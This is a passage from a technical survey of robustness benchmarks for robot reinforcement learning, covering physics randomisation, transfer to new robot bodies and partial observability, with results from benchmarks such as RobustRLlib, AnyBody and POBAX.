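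The worst case also depends on whether the adversary picks the physics once or again at every step. The two versions provably have the same solution only if the adversary's choice in one situation does not restrict its choices in others. Mass and friction break this condition, because a torso that is heavy at one step is normally still heavy at the next. Training a policy against physics that can change abruptly at every step may therefore prepare it for robots that cannot exist. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) uses an adversary that can change the physics only gradually, and reports the score under this adversary separately from the worst and average scores under fixed physics.

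### Why the range matters in domain randomisation

The benefit of domain randomisation depends on the range of physics parameters sampled in training. If the car trains on floors with friction from 0.6 to 1.0, braking 8.5 cm before the green zone is enough on all of them. On a wet floor with friction 0.2, the car needs 25 cm to stop, so the same policy slides into the zone. Widening the range to 0.1–1.0 covers the wet floor, but a policy that cannot tell the floors apart must start braking at the same distance from the zone on all of them. It either brakes very early even on dry floors or fails on the most slippery ones.

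Kim and Sreenath argue that domain randomisation can produce inefficient or over-cautious policies because it treats all sampled settings equally. This fits the result from Grigsby and colleagues, whose humanoid lost accuracy in distribution when trained under varied physics.

How the training program draws values within the range also matters. A uniform draw between 0.1 and 10 times normal friction gives above-normal friction 91% of the time. Chen and colleagues offer a log-uniform draw, which weights a tenfold decrease and a tenfold increase equally.

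One way to avoid the compromise is to give the policy the values of the physical parameters. Benjamins and colleagues studied this option by building CARL, a library that adds adjustable features such as gravity, friction and mass, together called the context, to existing simulated tasks. The tester sets the distributions of these features for training and testing, and decides whether the policy receives their values. They concluded from theory and experiment that policies generalise better when they receive the context, as one would expect if hidden physics makes the problem partially observable. They also found that varying the context made even simple tasks much harder to learn, and that naive solutions did not generalise across complex sets of contexts.

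A benchmark can use the same comparison to diagnose a failure. If the car fails on wet floors with friction hidden but succeeds with friction visible, it can brake properly but has trouble telling which floor it is on. If it fails either way, more information about friction is unlikely to be enough to fix the problem.

The four benchmarks overlap in the physics they change but support different claims.

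| Benchmark | Changes to the physics | How the test relates to training | What the score covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamins and colleagues: CARL | Features such as friction, gravity and mass | The tester sets both distributions and can show or hide the context | Chosen contexts, inside or outside the training range |
| Lyu and colleagues: ODRL | Fixed changes to friction, gravity, joint range and limb size | New physics, with a small amount of data from it | The changed robot only |
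| Zouitine and colleagues: RRLS | Friction and masses, or pushes on the body | Same ranges as training for domain randomisation and M2TD3 | Worst and average over a grid |
| Gu and colleagues: Robust Gymnasium | Gravity, wind and body shape, besides disturbed observations, actions and rewards | Disturbance in training and testing, or in testing only | Mostly reward under the chosen disturbance |

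### RobustRLlib: many methods on one set of shifts

Results from these benchmarks are hard to combine because each uses its own methods and shifts. RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, provides 23 algorithms through one interface. Six are standard and 17 are designed for robustness, including two that also limit unsafe behavior. Some of the 23 learn by acting in the simulator ("online") and others learn from a fixed set of recorded data ("offline").

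Seven fields define each perturbation:

- the source, meaning the part of the system that changes: dynamics, observations, actions, rewards or costs, timing, or the meaning and appearance of the scene;
- the factor within that source, such as gravity;
- the mode, such as random, adversarial or a set value;
- the magnitude;
- the resampling rule, which states whether the value changes at each step, changes at each episode or stays fixed;
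- an optional schedule;
- the seed for any random draws.

The size of a change doesn't fully describe a test, because its schedule also matters. In one of Hopper's tests, the motors have 80% of their normal gear ratio for the whole episode. In another, the ratio falls steadily from 100% to 80% over 1,000 steps. A paper could describe both as "a 20% reduction in motor gear", but the second leaves the robot close to normal for much of the episode.

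The benchmark has 273 configurations. The main grid contributes 220, a set of tests on single sources contributes 44, and the other nine include the combined shifts. Online and offline methods count separately, so there are fewer than 273 different physical situations. Of the 110 online settings in the main grid, 72 also appear among the 110 offline ones, with the same changes to gravity, body and motors on the same three walking robots.

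For the standard tasks, Chen and colleagues trained each method with five seeds, froze the policies, and ran each one for 20 episodes per condition. The episodes were paired, so every policy faced the same random draws and an easy set of starting positions could not favour one method. Most methods trained only under normal physics, but domain randomisation and RARL disturb the robot during training by design.

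The main grid sorts the shifts into four levels, which for the walking robots are changes of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in either direction. The robust methods' lead shrinks from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe, on a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores for each task. Both groups' scores fell as the shifts grew.

The levels are less orderly on some other tasks. For a robot arm that reaches towards a target, motor strength is 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 times normal at the first three levels and twice normal at the fourth. Doubling is the largest change in absolute terms but the smallest as a ratio, so the fourth level may well be the easiest.

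Part of the robust methods' overall lead comes from the algorithms they build on. Three offline methods that use a learned model to generate imagined futures beat the average standard method by 9.8 points, but they beat IQL, the standard algorithm all three build on, by only 2.5 points (95% interval −0.3 to 4.9). The online families kept more of their lead over their own base algorithms, at 5.5 and 6.6 points, though the training budgets were not always equal. The ATLA methods, which train against an adversary that corrupts the observations, had about five million steps, while plain PPO had two million.

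A method's stated target did not reliably predict where it did best. In the single-source tests, domain randomisation with SAC led the online methods both on changed physics, its intended target, and on delay, which it had not trained for. ATLA-SA, a version of ATLA with memory, led on corrupted observations and corrupted actions. All these tests used Hopper, so the ranking could differ on another robot. In the wider grid, methods that model or vary the dynamics did best on changed dynamics, so a method's stated target is still useful for choosing which methods to try.

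Domain randomisation helped the walking robots well outside the training range. Chen and colleagues drew gravity, body size and motor gear from 0.9 to 1.1 times normal for training, while the main test grid went from 0.6 to 1.4. They used only one training range for these robots, so the result does not show whether a wider one would have been better.

#### Combined shifts

Two further tests applied several shifts together, with settings taken from earlier work on transferring policies to real robots. In one, Hopper had altered friction, mass and motor gear, occasional pushes, noisy motors and a delay of one or two control steps. In the other, a robot arm called Pusher had altered masses, damping and motor gear, noisy sensors, an irregular control rate and a goal moved by 25 cm. Chen and colleagues ran their strongest online method, ATLA-SA, and their strongest offline one, RORL, which trains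 the policy to respond smoothly to small changes in its observations.

Changing the physics lowered scores the most in both tests. The next most harmful change was delay for Hopper, which lowered the score by about two thirds, and the moved goal for Pusher, which lowered it by a quarter. A late command can make a balancing robot like Hopper fall, which can't happen to Pusher's arm on a table. With all the shifts together, both methods scored less than half as much as under normal conditions.

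The ranking of the sources depends on how large each shift was. Pusher's joint damping ranged from 0.02 to 1,800 times normal and its link masses from 0.03 to 32 times, while the noise on each sensor was an eighth of that reading's usual spread. With milder physics and noisier sensors, the ranking could have been different. Tests should combine shifts as well as apply them separately, using ranges measured on the robot that the policy will control.

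#### A humanoid, a drawer and a model that uses cameras

Chen and colleagues also tested five PPO-based methods in simulation on a Unitree G1 humanoid and on a Franka arm opening a drawer. These tests used three seeds and 128 episodes per condition. On the humanoid, the two policies with the highest walking scores stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes when commands arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late.

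The drawer-opening test shows that a success rate can hide a safety failure. PPO with domain randomisation matched the 99.6% performance of SPiDR, a method that combines domain randomisation with a penalty for actions whose safety is uncertain. But SPiDR kept strain on the arm's joint limits within the allowed amount in 84% of episodes, while PPO with domain randomisation never did.

The last test used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it on demonstrations of a two-armed robot putting a battery into a computer mouse, then applied eight kinds of shift. The model kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33% under the strongest image blur. The blur altered the images by only 13%, while a change in brightness altered them about seven times as much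 and barely reduced performance. How much a shift changes the input is therefore a poor measure of its severity.

Chen and colleagues based the 0.95 on how closely the robot's joints followed a recorded demonstration when one fine-tuned model controlled it. A robot can follow the right path after dropping the battery, so the 0.95 does not mean that it inserted the battery 95% as often.

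## Change the robot's body and controls

Limb-length edits like those in ODRL leave the robot's controls alone, but replacing one robot with another usually changes them.

### Five robots and the same task

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym with three robots: Point, Car and Doggo. Ji and colleagues kept all three in Safety-Gymnasium and added Racecar and Ant. Each robot can attempt tasks such as reaching a goal or pushing a box among the same obstacles, so a designer can change the robot without changing the task.

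| Robot | What the actions control | What makes control harder |
|---|---|---|
| Point | 2: moving forwards or backwards, and turning | Very little, since each action has one job |
| Car | 2: force on the left wheel and on the right wheel | Driving straight and turning both need the two wheels to work together |
| Racecar | 2: wheel speed and steering angle | It can't turn on the spot, so it has to start its turns early |
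| Ant | 8: torque at two joints in each of four legs | It has to learn to walk before it can go anywhere |
| Doggo | 12: two hip movements and a knee in each of four legs | It also has to walk, with three joints per leg to coordinate |

A policy trained on Point would not make Ant walk, even if a designer trimmed Ant's sensor readings to fit the policy and set Ant's six extra actions to zero. Point moves forward as soon as the policy outputs one positive number, but Ant needs a repeating pattern of torques across its legs, and training on Point involves no such pattern.

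Comparing these robots therefore usually means retraining the agent for each one. If Ant scores worse than Point, it may walk badly, navigate badly, or have needed more training. Also running every robot in an empty arena helps separate these causes. If Ant rarely reaches the goal even there, most of its trouble among obstacles is probably with walking.

Another option is to give each robot its own low-level controller that accepts the same commands, such as "move at 0.5 m/s and turn left". The same navigation policy can then run on different robots. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (Ai, Dai and colleagues, 2025) notes that many earlier multi-robot policies depend on such controllers. The score then depends on the low-level controller as well as the policy, so a fair report has to describe both.

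### Size, joint structure and control mode

Changing a robot's body can mean changing its size, its joint structure or its control mode. Size covers the lengths and masses of the parts, and joint structure covers the number of joints and how they connect. The control mode determines whether an output is a torque, a target angle for a joint, or a target position for the robot's hand. Swapping one commercial robot for another often changes all three, which leaves three possible causes for a drop in score.

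A benchmark can change the control mode while keeping the same body, as SpecRLBench does with its two arm modes. Safety-Gymnasium also has versions of some robots in which several policies each control part of one body. The control mode affects what a robot can do. In *AnyBody* (2025), Parakh, Kirchmeyer and colleagues chose joint control for a benchmark of robot arms because commands for the hand alone ignore collisions between the rest of the arm and its surroundings, and because an arm may push an object with a part other than the hand.

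### What one policy needs to control many bodies

Testing zero-shot transfer between bodies requires one policy that can run on all of them. Most such policies take a description of the body as input, use the same network weights for every joint or limb, and output actions in a common format.

AnyBody describes a robot as a list of rigid parts, or links, with 48 numbers for each. They give the link's shape, the link it hangs from, the type and axis of the joint between them, and the joint's current position. Ai and colleagues describe each joint by a set of fixed properties d_j, and combine it with the joint's current readings o_j in three steps:

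1. The network encodes each joint's readings and weights them by the joint's description: z_j = w(d_j) · f(o_j).
2. It adds these up over all joints, z = Σ z_j, and combines the sum with readings for the whole robot, such as its velocity, to get one vector h.
3. It computes an action for each joint in turn: a_j = g(d_j, h, z_j).

The functions w, f and g are the same for every joint, so a robot gets one action per joint, whether it has 12 joints or 20.

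A fixed-size network can also work if the designer reserves a slot for every joint that any robot has and ignores the slots a given robot doesn't use. Each slot must then mean the same thing on every robot. For *H-Zero*, a policy for many humanoids, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) convert each joint angle q to s(q − b), where b is the angle in a standard upright pose and s is 1 or −1 depending on the joint's direction. Suppose one robot stands with its knee at 0.4 radians and bends it by increasing the angle, while another stands with its knee at −0.3 and bends it by decreasing the angle. After each knee bends by 0.2 radians, the sensors read 0.6 and −0.5, but both readings convert to 0.2. Without this conversion, the same command would bend one knee and straighten the other.

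Describing the body to the policy doesn't always help. Lin and colleagues trained on three humanoids and measured how long the policy kept unseen robots going, as a share of the full episode. The average was 41% when the policy received the description, 54% without any description, and 58% when only the critic received it. The critic estimates future reward during training and isn't needed afterwards. With only three bodies, the descriptions formed separate clusters, so a policy could use them to recognise a familiar robot without learning what a longer leg or a heavier trunk does.

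The order in which joints or limbs enter the network can also matter. In *RecMorph*, Rao, Liu and colleagues (2026) pass information from limb to limb in a sequence that follows the body's branches. Several sequences fit the same body, because the left leg can come before or after the right. When they changed the order but not the robots, two policies trained on a single order lost 61% and 64% of their reward, while policies trained on many orders lost 4% and 7%. A benchmark can include the same check with little effort, and a policy that fails it will probably also have trouble with real changes to the body.

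### New arms in AnyBody

AnyBody has two tasks, reaching a point with the end of the arm and pushing a block across a line. Parakh and colleagues sort the tests by how the new robot relates to the training robots.

| Test | Training robots | New robot |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Ten versions of a simple arm with different link sizes | Another version of it |
| Interpolation | Ten rescaled versions of the Franka Panda arm | The original Panda |
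| Composition | Arms with various tools | A familiar arm with a familiar tool, in a new pairing |
| Composition, across tasks | A flat plate that pushes, and a UR5 arm with a stick that reaches | A UR5 with a plate, which has to push |
| Extrapolation | Simple sticks, jointed links and basic shapes | A chain built from similar elements |
| Extrapolation | Nine arms, most of them commercial models | A WidowX arm with a different structure |

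The interpolation tests change the robot's size, while the extrapolation tests change its joint structure. The control mode stays the same throughout because every policy outputs changes in joint position.

Transfer worked on the simple arm, where the best shared policy scored 64.2 for reaching on its training arms and 61.9 on the unseen one, on a scale where random actions score 0. Policies that were each trained on a single arm averaged 33.4 and 25.6. On most of the composition and extrapolation tests, the shared policies did much worse than the single-robot ones, and in the pushing test on the WidowX they succeeded 0% of the time. Training them further on the new robots, for up to 30,000 steps, worked better than starting from scratch but didn't match single-robot training.

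Training details made a large difference. The same type of network scored only 8.8 on its training arms and 12.3 on the unseen one before Parakh and colleagues rescaled its estimates of future reward and made it choose from a fixed set of joint movements. Before these changes, it had barely learned the training task, like RL² in the tests by Packer and colleagues, so its low score on the new arm is weak evidence about transfer. Each row of the table also includes only one new robot, so the 0% applies to the WidowX and may not hold for other unfamiliar arms.

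### Seven humanoids getting up from the floor

A leave-one-out test makes fuller use of a small set of robots by holding out each one in turn and training on the rest. Spraggett (2025), in *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies*, did this with seven simulated humanoids that were 0.48 to 0.81 m tall and weighed 2.8 to 7.9 kg. The policy controlled each robot's shoulders, elbows, hips, knees and ankles, and received no description of its body. To succeed, a robot had to raise its head to the required height and keep it there until the episode ended. Spraggett trained ten seeds for each set of six robots and tested each policy on 100 falls per robot.

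Policies that had never trained on Wolfgang, a 0.77 m robot, succeeded on it 72% of the time. Zero-shot success rates on the other six robots ranged from 17% to 42%, so the average over all seven was between 28% and 43%.

The higher figure in the paper's abstract, up to 86%, comes from a separate experiment in which Spraggett trained agents on different numbers of robots and tested them on Wolfgang. Success rose from 37% with one training robot to 86% with four, then dipped with six. Picking the best training set this way requires test results from Wolfgang, and nobody would have such results for a new robot.

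Spraggett also trained specialists, and most of them did better than the shared policies, by up to 20 points. The low zero-shot rates on those robots therefore can't be explained only by the robots being unable to get up. NUGUS, the tallest robot, was an exception. Its specialist succeeded only about 20% of the time, while a shared policy trained on NUGUS and five other robots reached 81%. Because a specialist can fail to learn, its success rate is a reference for how hard a condition is, not an upper limit on what a policy can achieve.

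### An eighth quadruped

Transfer to a new body can work much better when the bodies share a joint structure. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) trains a policy on seven four-legged robots and tests it on an eighth. Its method, QWM, first trains a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will observe after each action, and then uses these predictions to train the policy. The world model also receives a description of the robot's body, including leg lengths, hip spacing, mass and motor strength relative to weight.

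The main comparison is with a PPO policy that receives the same description but has no world model. Both methods learned to control a mixed set of training robots about equally well, although PPO needed roughly twice as many steps to begin converging. The table gives the average reward, then the average episode length out of a maximum of 1,000 steps, over five seeds.

| New robot | PPO with the description | QWM | Specialist |
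|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal-D | 10.1 (530) | 18.2 (949) | 21.8 (981) |
| Unitree Go1 | 23.1 (602) | 35.5 (974) | 39.7 (996) |
| Unitree B2 | −0.2 (337) | 12.1 (925) | 13.6 (961) |

Interpreting these results requires comparing each agent with the specialist for the same robot. QWM's reward on B2 is a third of its reward on Go1, but the B2 specialist's reward is also about a third of the Go1 specialist's, so most of the difference comes from the robot and its scoring. PPO's negative reward on B2 does show a failure to transfer, because a specialist could do far better.

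The researchers attribute QWM's advantage to the robot's motion varying more smoothly with its body than the right actions do. A slightly longer or heavier leg changes the motion slightly, but it may require quite a different way of walking. A network that predicts motion can therefore interpolate between familiar bodies more easily than one that chooses actions directly. When the researchers corrupted the body description by 20%, QWM kept about 80% of its episode length and the PPO policy kept about a third, probably because the world model can also use the robot's observed motion to correct a wrong description.

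QWM also ran on real ANYmal-D and Go1 robots, without falling in ten one-minute trials on each. Its average error in forward and sideways speed was 0.30 m/s on the ANYmal-D and 0.34 m/s on the Go1, compared with 0.28 and 0.31 m/s for specialists. All these robots have 12 joints and three segments per leg, and the tests were all on flat ground. The results support transfer between quadrupeds of different sizes, but they do not show what would happen with an extra joint in each leg.

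### Shared training in RecMorph

RecMorph covers more varied bodies. Rao and colleagues trained one policy on 100 simulated creatures with up to 12 limbs, then tested it without further training after changing the creatures' dynamics, geometry or joint structure. Their policy generally kept more of its performance than other multi-body policies.

Two of their other results are about shared training but are easy to mistake for transfer. In one, Rao and colleagues used bodies with up to 30 limbs, but they trained a new policy on those larger bodies. In the other, one policy controlled four quadrupeds, Go1, Go2, ANYmal-B and ANYmal-C, after training on all four. Each robot had its own reference pose, joint limits and motor settings in a layer below the policy. At normal friction, the shared policy fell in 7% of episodes and the specialists in 17%, though both rates varied widely between seeds.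 This is good evidence that an operator with these four robots could use one policy for all of them, but not that the policy would work on a fifth robot.

The advantage also depended on floor friction. At low friction, the fall rate of RecMorph, the shared policy, rose to 77%, compared with 28% for the specialists. MetaMorph, another shared policy, fell in only 36% of episodes, but it had fewer chances to fall because it covered an average of 1.4 m, compared with RecMorph's 13 m.

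### Survival without movement

The same problem can make a failed transfer look perfect. In *MorFiC*, Mishra, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained policies on one quadruped, the Unitree Go2, while randomising its joint limits and masses, with body masses ranging from 3.3 to 6.9 kg. They then commanded seven robots, including the Go2, to walk at 2 m/s and recorded their speed and survival rate (the share of runs that reached the time limit).

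| New robot | Body mass | Plain PPO: speed, survival | MorFiC: speed, survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 | 4.8 kg | 1.93 m/s, 91% | 2.06 m/s, 55% |
| AlienGo | 11.6 kg | 0.27 m/s, 0% | 1.98 m/s, 100% |
| ANYmal-C | 18.2 kg | 0.11 m/s, 14% | 0.25 m/s, 97% |
| B1 | 29.5 kg | 0.21 m/s, 100% | 0.22 m/s, 100% |

Survival and speed can each mislead when used alone to judge transfer. MorFiC had a perfect survival rate on B1, but the robot moved at about a tenth of the commanded speed, which Mishra and colleagues count as a failure. They saw robots survive while dragging themselves along, crouching in a collapsed posture or waving their legs while upside down. On Go1, MorFiC was slightly faster than plain PPO but survived far less often.

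A benchmark can avoid both errors by defining success over the whole episode, for example as staying upright and averaging at least 80% of the commanded speed. It should still report falls and timeouts separately, because a robot falling on someone is a different safety problem from one standing still.

MorFiC's success on AlienGo comes from a change to the critic. The same posture and speed can lead to a fall on one body and a steady walk on another. A critic that can't tell the bodies apart predicts something in between, so training reinforces or discourages the wrong actions. Mishra and colleagues used the body description to rescale the critic's internal signals, which worked better on AlienGo than adding the description to the critic's inputs (1.98 m/s against 0.40 m/s). This fits Lin and colleagues' finding that the description helped most when only the critic received it.

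### Whether more training bodies help

If a policy has trained on enough bodies, a new body may resemble several of them. Ai and colleagues tested this idea by generating 1,012 robots: 348 humanoids, 332 quadrupeds and 332 hexapods. They varied the sizes of the parts, the number of knees per leg and the range of each joint. They held out a random 20% of the robots for testing and trained policies on between 5% and 100% of the rest.

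The first stage of training used PPO to train a specialist policy for each robot, which took 160 graphics processors about five days. In the second stage, a single policy learned to imitate the specialists. Only the first stage used reinforcement learning, so the experiment measures how well a policy trained by imitation generalizes to new robot bodies.

Within one class of robot, increasing the share of training bodies used from 5% to 100% could double the reward on unseen bodies. Quadrupeds and hexapods stopped improving at around 100 training bodies, while humanoids continued to improve. To check whether the extra data could explain the gain, Ai and colleagues kept 5% of the bodies and collected more data from each, but the reward soon stopped improving.

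This mostly tests interpolation, because the training and test robots came from the same generator and were split at random. A harder test would hold out every robot with a certain number of knees. The best policy also got a real Go2 quadruped and a real H1 humanoid to walk, though the humanoid walked less well. Neither robot was in the training set, but robots with similar joint structures were.

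In *OmniAct*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used far more bodies, for tasks such as picking up objects and opening things. They generated about a million robot arms, used a planner to produce successful demonstrations, and trained one policy to imitate them, without any reinforcement learning. The policy succeeded in 63.0% of 2,000 test episodes in which both the arm and the scene were new. Success fell to 56.5% when they trained on half the arms and to 36.2% with an eighth. The dataset has little more than one demonstration per arm, so removing arms also removed demonstrations, which may explain part of the drop.

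The test uses only episodes in which the planner had already completed the task with the same arm, so none of the failures are due to an arm that physically can't do the job. That makes the selection worth copying, but it also limits the claim, because the generator discarded more than 99% of its candidate arms for hitting themselves or being unable to grasp.

### Bodies far from the training set

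The number of training bodies matters less when the new robot is unlike all of them. Lin and colleagues trained policies on different sets of humanoids, then tested them on other humanoids and on quadrupeds made to walk on their hind legs. The middle column below averages their results over the same seven humanoids, none of which was in any training set. The figures are shares of the full episode length.

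| Training robots | Seven unseen humanoids | Unseen upright quadrupeds |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | 27% | 3–12% |
| H1, N1 | 75% | 3–12% |
| H1, N1, GR1 | 81% | 3–13% |
| H1, N1, G1 | 78% | 3–15% |
| H1, N1, G1 and the quadruped A1 | 80% | Go2 99%, AlienGo 70% |
| H1, N1, G1, GR1 and the quadruped Go2 | 73% | A1 99%, AlienGo 99% |

Adding a second humanoid to the training set greatly improved performance on the other humanoids, but the third, fourth and fifth robots made almost no further difference. Extra humanoids did not help the quadrupeds, but training on a single quadruped let most of the others last for nearly a full episode. An average over all unseen robots would hide this pattern and make it look as if performance simply rises with the number of training robots. The results don't include the spread across seeds, and episode length has the weakness that Mishra and colleagues describe,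 so small differences in the table mean little.

Where transfer fell short, brief adaptation often made up the difference. For the humanoid Adam, 2,000 rounds of further training matched the reward of 50,000 rounds from scratch. This is weak transfer, because the comparison leaves out the 50,000 rounds of earlier training, which an operator can reuse for several new robots.

Spraggett's experiment showed that variety alone was not enough. Training on three very different humanoids, with none in between, gave at most 16% success on the two test robots. Training on three more similar humanoids worked much better. A wider range of physics did not solve the problem for Mishra and colleagues either. When they added much heavier bodies to the randomisation, B1 still moved at only 0.20 m/s, and AlienGo slowed from 1.98 to 1.55 m/s.

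They also ran the published policy from Ai and colleagues on their own test robots. It reached 1.94 m/s on Go1, close to the commanded 2 m/s, but only 0.41 m/s on AlienGo, where every run ended before the time limit. On the much heavier B1 it moved at 2.86 m/s, well above the command. How much a robot differs from the training robots matters, but a single measure such as mass doesn't predict which robots will fail.

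OmniAct offers the strongest case for training on many bodies, but the policy also needed a description of the arm's joints and their positions in the camera view. Fan and colleagues tested it on a real OpenYAM arm, which is lighter and has a shorter reach than nearly all the training arms, with a gripper that was new to the policy. OmniAct completed 13 of 20 pick-and-place trials, while a policy trained on the same demonstrations without the description completed none. On a Franka arm, which is closer to the training arms, the same two policies completed 14 and 11 of 20, and in simulation they were five points apart. Testing only on typical bodies would therefore have missed most of the description's benefit.

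## Limit what the robot observes

A designer can limit what a robot observes without changing its body or physics by altering only the observation function, which turns the state of the simulated world into sensor readings. The robot still responds to actions in the same way, but its policy receives less information. Hiding information often changes other things too, such as the size of the input, so a lower score doesn't prove that the policy needed what was hidden.

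### Five ways to hide information

| Restriction | What the policy loses | What memory can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Remove velocities | How fast the robot or an obstacle is moving | Most of it, from the change between positions |
| Add noise | The precision of each reading | Some of it, by averaging readings of things that change slowly |
| Shorten the sensing range | Everything beyond the limit | Objects the robot passed earlier, but not ones it has never been near |
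| Block the view (occlusion) | Objects behind other objects | Objects that were visible earlier, though a moving one may have gone elsewhere |
| Replace state readings with a camera image | Velocities, exact distances and anything out of frame | Velocities and some hidden objects, from earlier images |

In Safety-Gymnasium's exponential LiDAR mode, the same noise in a reading causes a larger distance error for far zones than for near ones. With α = 1 per metre, a zone 3 m away gives a reading of 0.05 and a zone 0.5 m away gives 0.61. An error of 0.01 in the reading shifts the estimated distance by about 20 cm at 3 m, but by less than 2 cm at 0.5 m.

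A shorter sensing range can make the task harder for every policy, with or without memory. On a floor with friction 0.08, the car needs 64 cm to stop from 1 m/s. If its LiDAR detects zones only within 50 cm, it must stay below about 0.88 m/s to be sure of stopping in time. Some timeouts would then be unavoidable.

An agent with memory can compensate more easily when readings drop out at random, because the last reading is usually still nearly right. *Robust Recurrent Reinforcement Learning under Evolving Hidden Disturbances* (2023) describes earlier tests of LSTM-TD3, a version of TD3 whose network carries information from step to step. The tests removed parts of the state, added noise or randomly dropped observations. LSTM-TD3's advantage over plain TD3 was clearest with dropped observations.

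### Why two positions reveal a velocity

Suppose the car is parked and its LiDAR shows the green zone 2.00 m ahead. From this reading alone, the zone could be approaching, moving away or standing still. A tenth of a second later it is 1.95 m away, so its velocity relative to the car is

v = (1.95 − 2.00) / 0.1 = −0.5 m/s.

At that speed, the zone will reach the car in about four seconds. If the car had rolled forward 3 cm between the readings, the zone would have moved only 2 cm, at 0.2 m/s. The policy also needs the car's own speed to separate the two motions.

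Estimating velocity by subtracting positions magnifies noise. If each position has a typical error of 1 cm and the positions are 0.1 s apart, the estimated velocity has a typical error of √2 × 1 cm / 0.1 s, or 14 cm/s. Using positions half a second apart reduces this to 2.8 cm/s, but the estimate is misleading if the zone changed speed in between.

*Missing Velocity in Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hart, Waltz and Okhrin, 2021) tested whether policies learn to use past positions in this way. In the simpler of its tasks, a vehicle had to steer through a 50-metre gap between two obstacles that drifted sideways together. The paper compared plain TD3 with LSTM-TD3 and with frame stacking, which feeds the current observation and the previous two into an ordinary network. Each method trained for 15 million steps with ten seeds.

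Without the obstacles' velocities, plain TD3 rarely got through the gap. Both forms of memory did much better, but neither scored as well as policies that were given the velocities. In a harder task with 12 obstacles, memory gave no improvement, even though the obstacles moved at constant velocity and their velocities could be worked out from their past positions. Hart and colleagues suspect that the policy with memory relied on current positions and never learned to predict the obstacles' paths and prioritise the dangerous ones.

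Training can help a network with this more directly. *Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave a drone's policy the last 15 depth readings and also trained its network to predict the collision risk in each direction. The simulator computed the correct risk values from the obstacles' true positions and velocities, which the policy never received.

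### Missing information, larger inputs and noise

Frame stacking restores information but makes the input larger. In the 12-obstacle task, the full state has 50 numbers and the version without velocities has 26. Stacking three frames without velocities gives 78 numbers, more than the full state. *Two-step dynamic obstacle avoidance* (2023) raises this objection and adds that stacking limits the policy to a fixed number of frames. Hart and colleagues found that frame stacking did slightly worse than the other two methods in this task, possibly because of the larger input.

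Changing the field of view can confound a test in the same way. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests policies in small grid worlds where the agent normally observes the 7 × 7 squares around it. Cutting the view to 5 × 5 hides squares but also shrinks the input. Showing the whole grid reveals more squares, but it also replaces the agent-centred view with fixed coordinates. In StarCraft battles, the same paper changes the sight radius from 9 to 5 or 15 and hides the entries for units outside it. Blanking entries is a better way to isolate the effect of missing information, provided the input keeps its size and layout.

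A few extra runs can help separate the causes.

| Possible cause | Run to add | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Replace the hidden values with a constant and add a flag that marks them as missing | The score falls although the input is no smaller and no noisier |
| Larger input | Stack three copies of the current frame in place of three successive frames | The score falls although no information has gone |
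| Noise | Keep every reading and raise the noise in steps, with a new policy trained at each level | The score falls steadily as the noise grows |

Retraining at each noise level matters because a policy trained on clean readings may fail on noisy ones simply because they are unfamiliar.

Missing information may also not be the main problem. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) trained a simulated arm to reach past two pillars without observing their thickness or their small random movements. When the pillars' radius grew from the 3 cm used in training to 5.5 cm, the share of episodes in which the arm reached its goal without a collision fell from 92.5% to 9.5%.

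Hao then retrained the policies with eight extra inputs that described the pillars. At the largest radius they still collided in 83.1% of episodes, compared with 90.4% before, a difference that was not statistically significant. A hand-written planner that received the pillars' positions and radius never collided and reached 90% of the goals, so a controller could solve the task with that information. Adding a reward term that penalised closeness to the pillars did help. With it, even the policies that couldn't observe the pillars succeeded safely 89.4% of the time at the largest radius. Hao suggests that the original collision penalty was too small to make a detour worthwhile, but did not test this.

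### Replacing LiDAR with a camera

A small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, while the car's onboard sensors produce 24. The simulated LiDAR also handles much of the perception, because it reports the distance to each class of object separately. With a camera, the policy has to learn which pixels belong to the green zone and how the zone's apparent size relates to its distance. This usually requires a different type of network, and the policy becomes sensitive to lighting and to faults such as the image blur in RobustRLlib.

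Replacing LiDAR with a camera removes exact distances and whatever lies behind the car, but it can also add colours, shapes and objects that the LiDAR was not set up to detect. The difference in score between a LiDAR policy and a camera policy therefore does not measure the effect of partial observability.

Two intermediate conditions make the comparison more useful. One restricts the LiDAR to the camera's field of view, which shows how much the policy loses by not sensing what is behind the car. The other provides both the image and the full LiDAR readings. This policy has all the information that a LiDAR-only policy has, so if it does worse, the image has made learning harder. Designers can also simplify the image. Mei and colleagues reduce each depth image to a grid of 34 × 6 distances, which is much closer to a LiDAR scan than to a photograph.

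### POBAX: can memory improve the score?

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents POBAX, a benchmark that starts from eight common forms of partial observability. A higher score on its tasks is meant to be good evidence that a method copes better with hidden information.

| Form | What the agent lacks | Tasks in POBAX |
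|---|---|---|
| Noisy state features | Exact values | None |
| Visual occlusion | A view of things that are blocked or too far away | Ant and HalfCheetah from images, Crafter |
| Object uncertainty and tracking | The state of particular objects | T-Maze, RockSample, Crafter |
| Spatial uncertainty | Its own location or a map | Battleship, two mazes, Crafter |
| Moment features | Positions or velocities | HalfCheetah and Walker with velocities only, Ant and HalfCheetah from images |
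| Unknown opposition | How its opponents will act | None |
| Episode nonstationarity | What has changed since the last episode | Battleship, two mazes |
| Needle in a haystack | A long random sequence it has to repeat | None |

The team left out three forms of partial observability. They excluded noise because agents without memory already do well on the usual noisy tasks, opponents because other benchmarks cover them, and repeating a random sequence because it tests only the length of an agent's memory.

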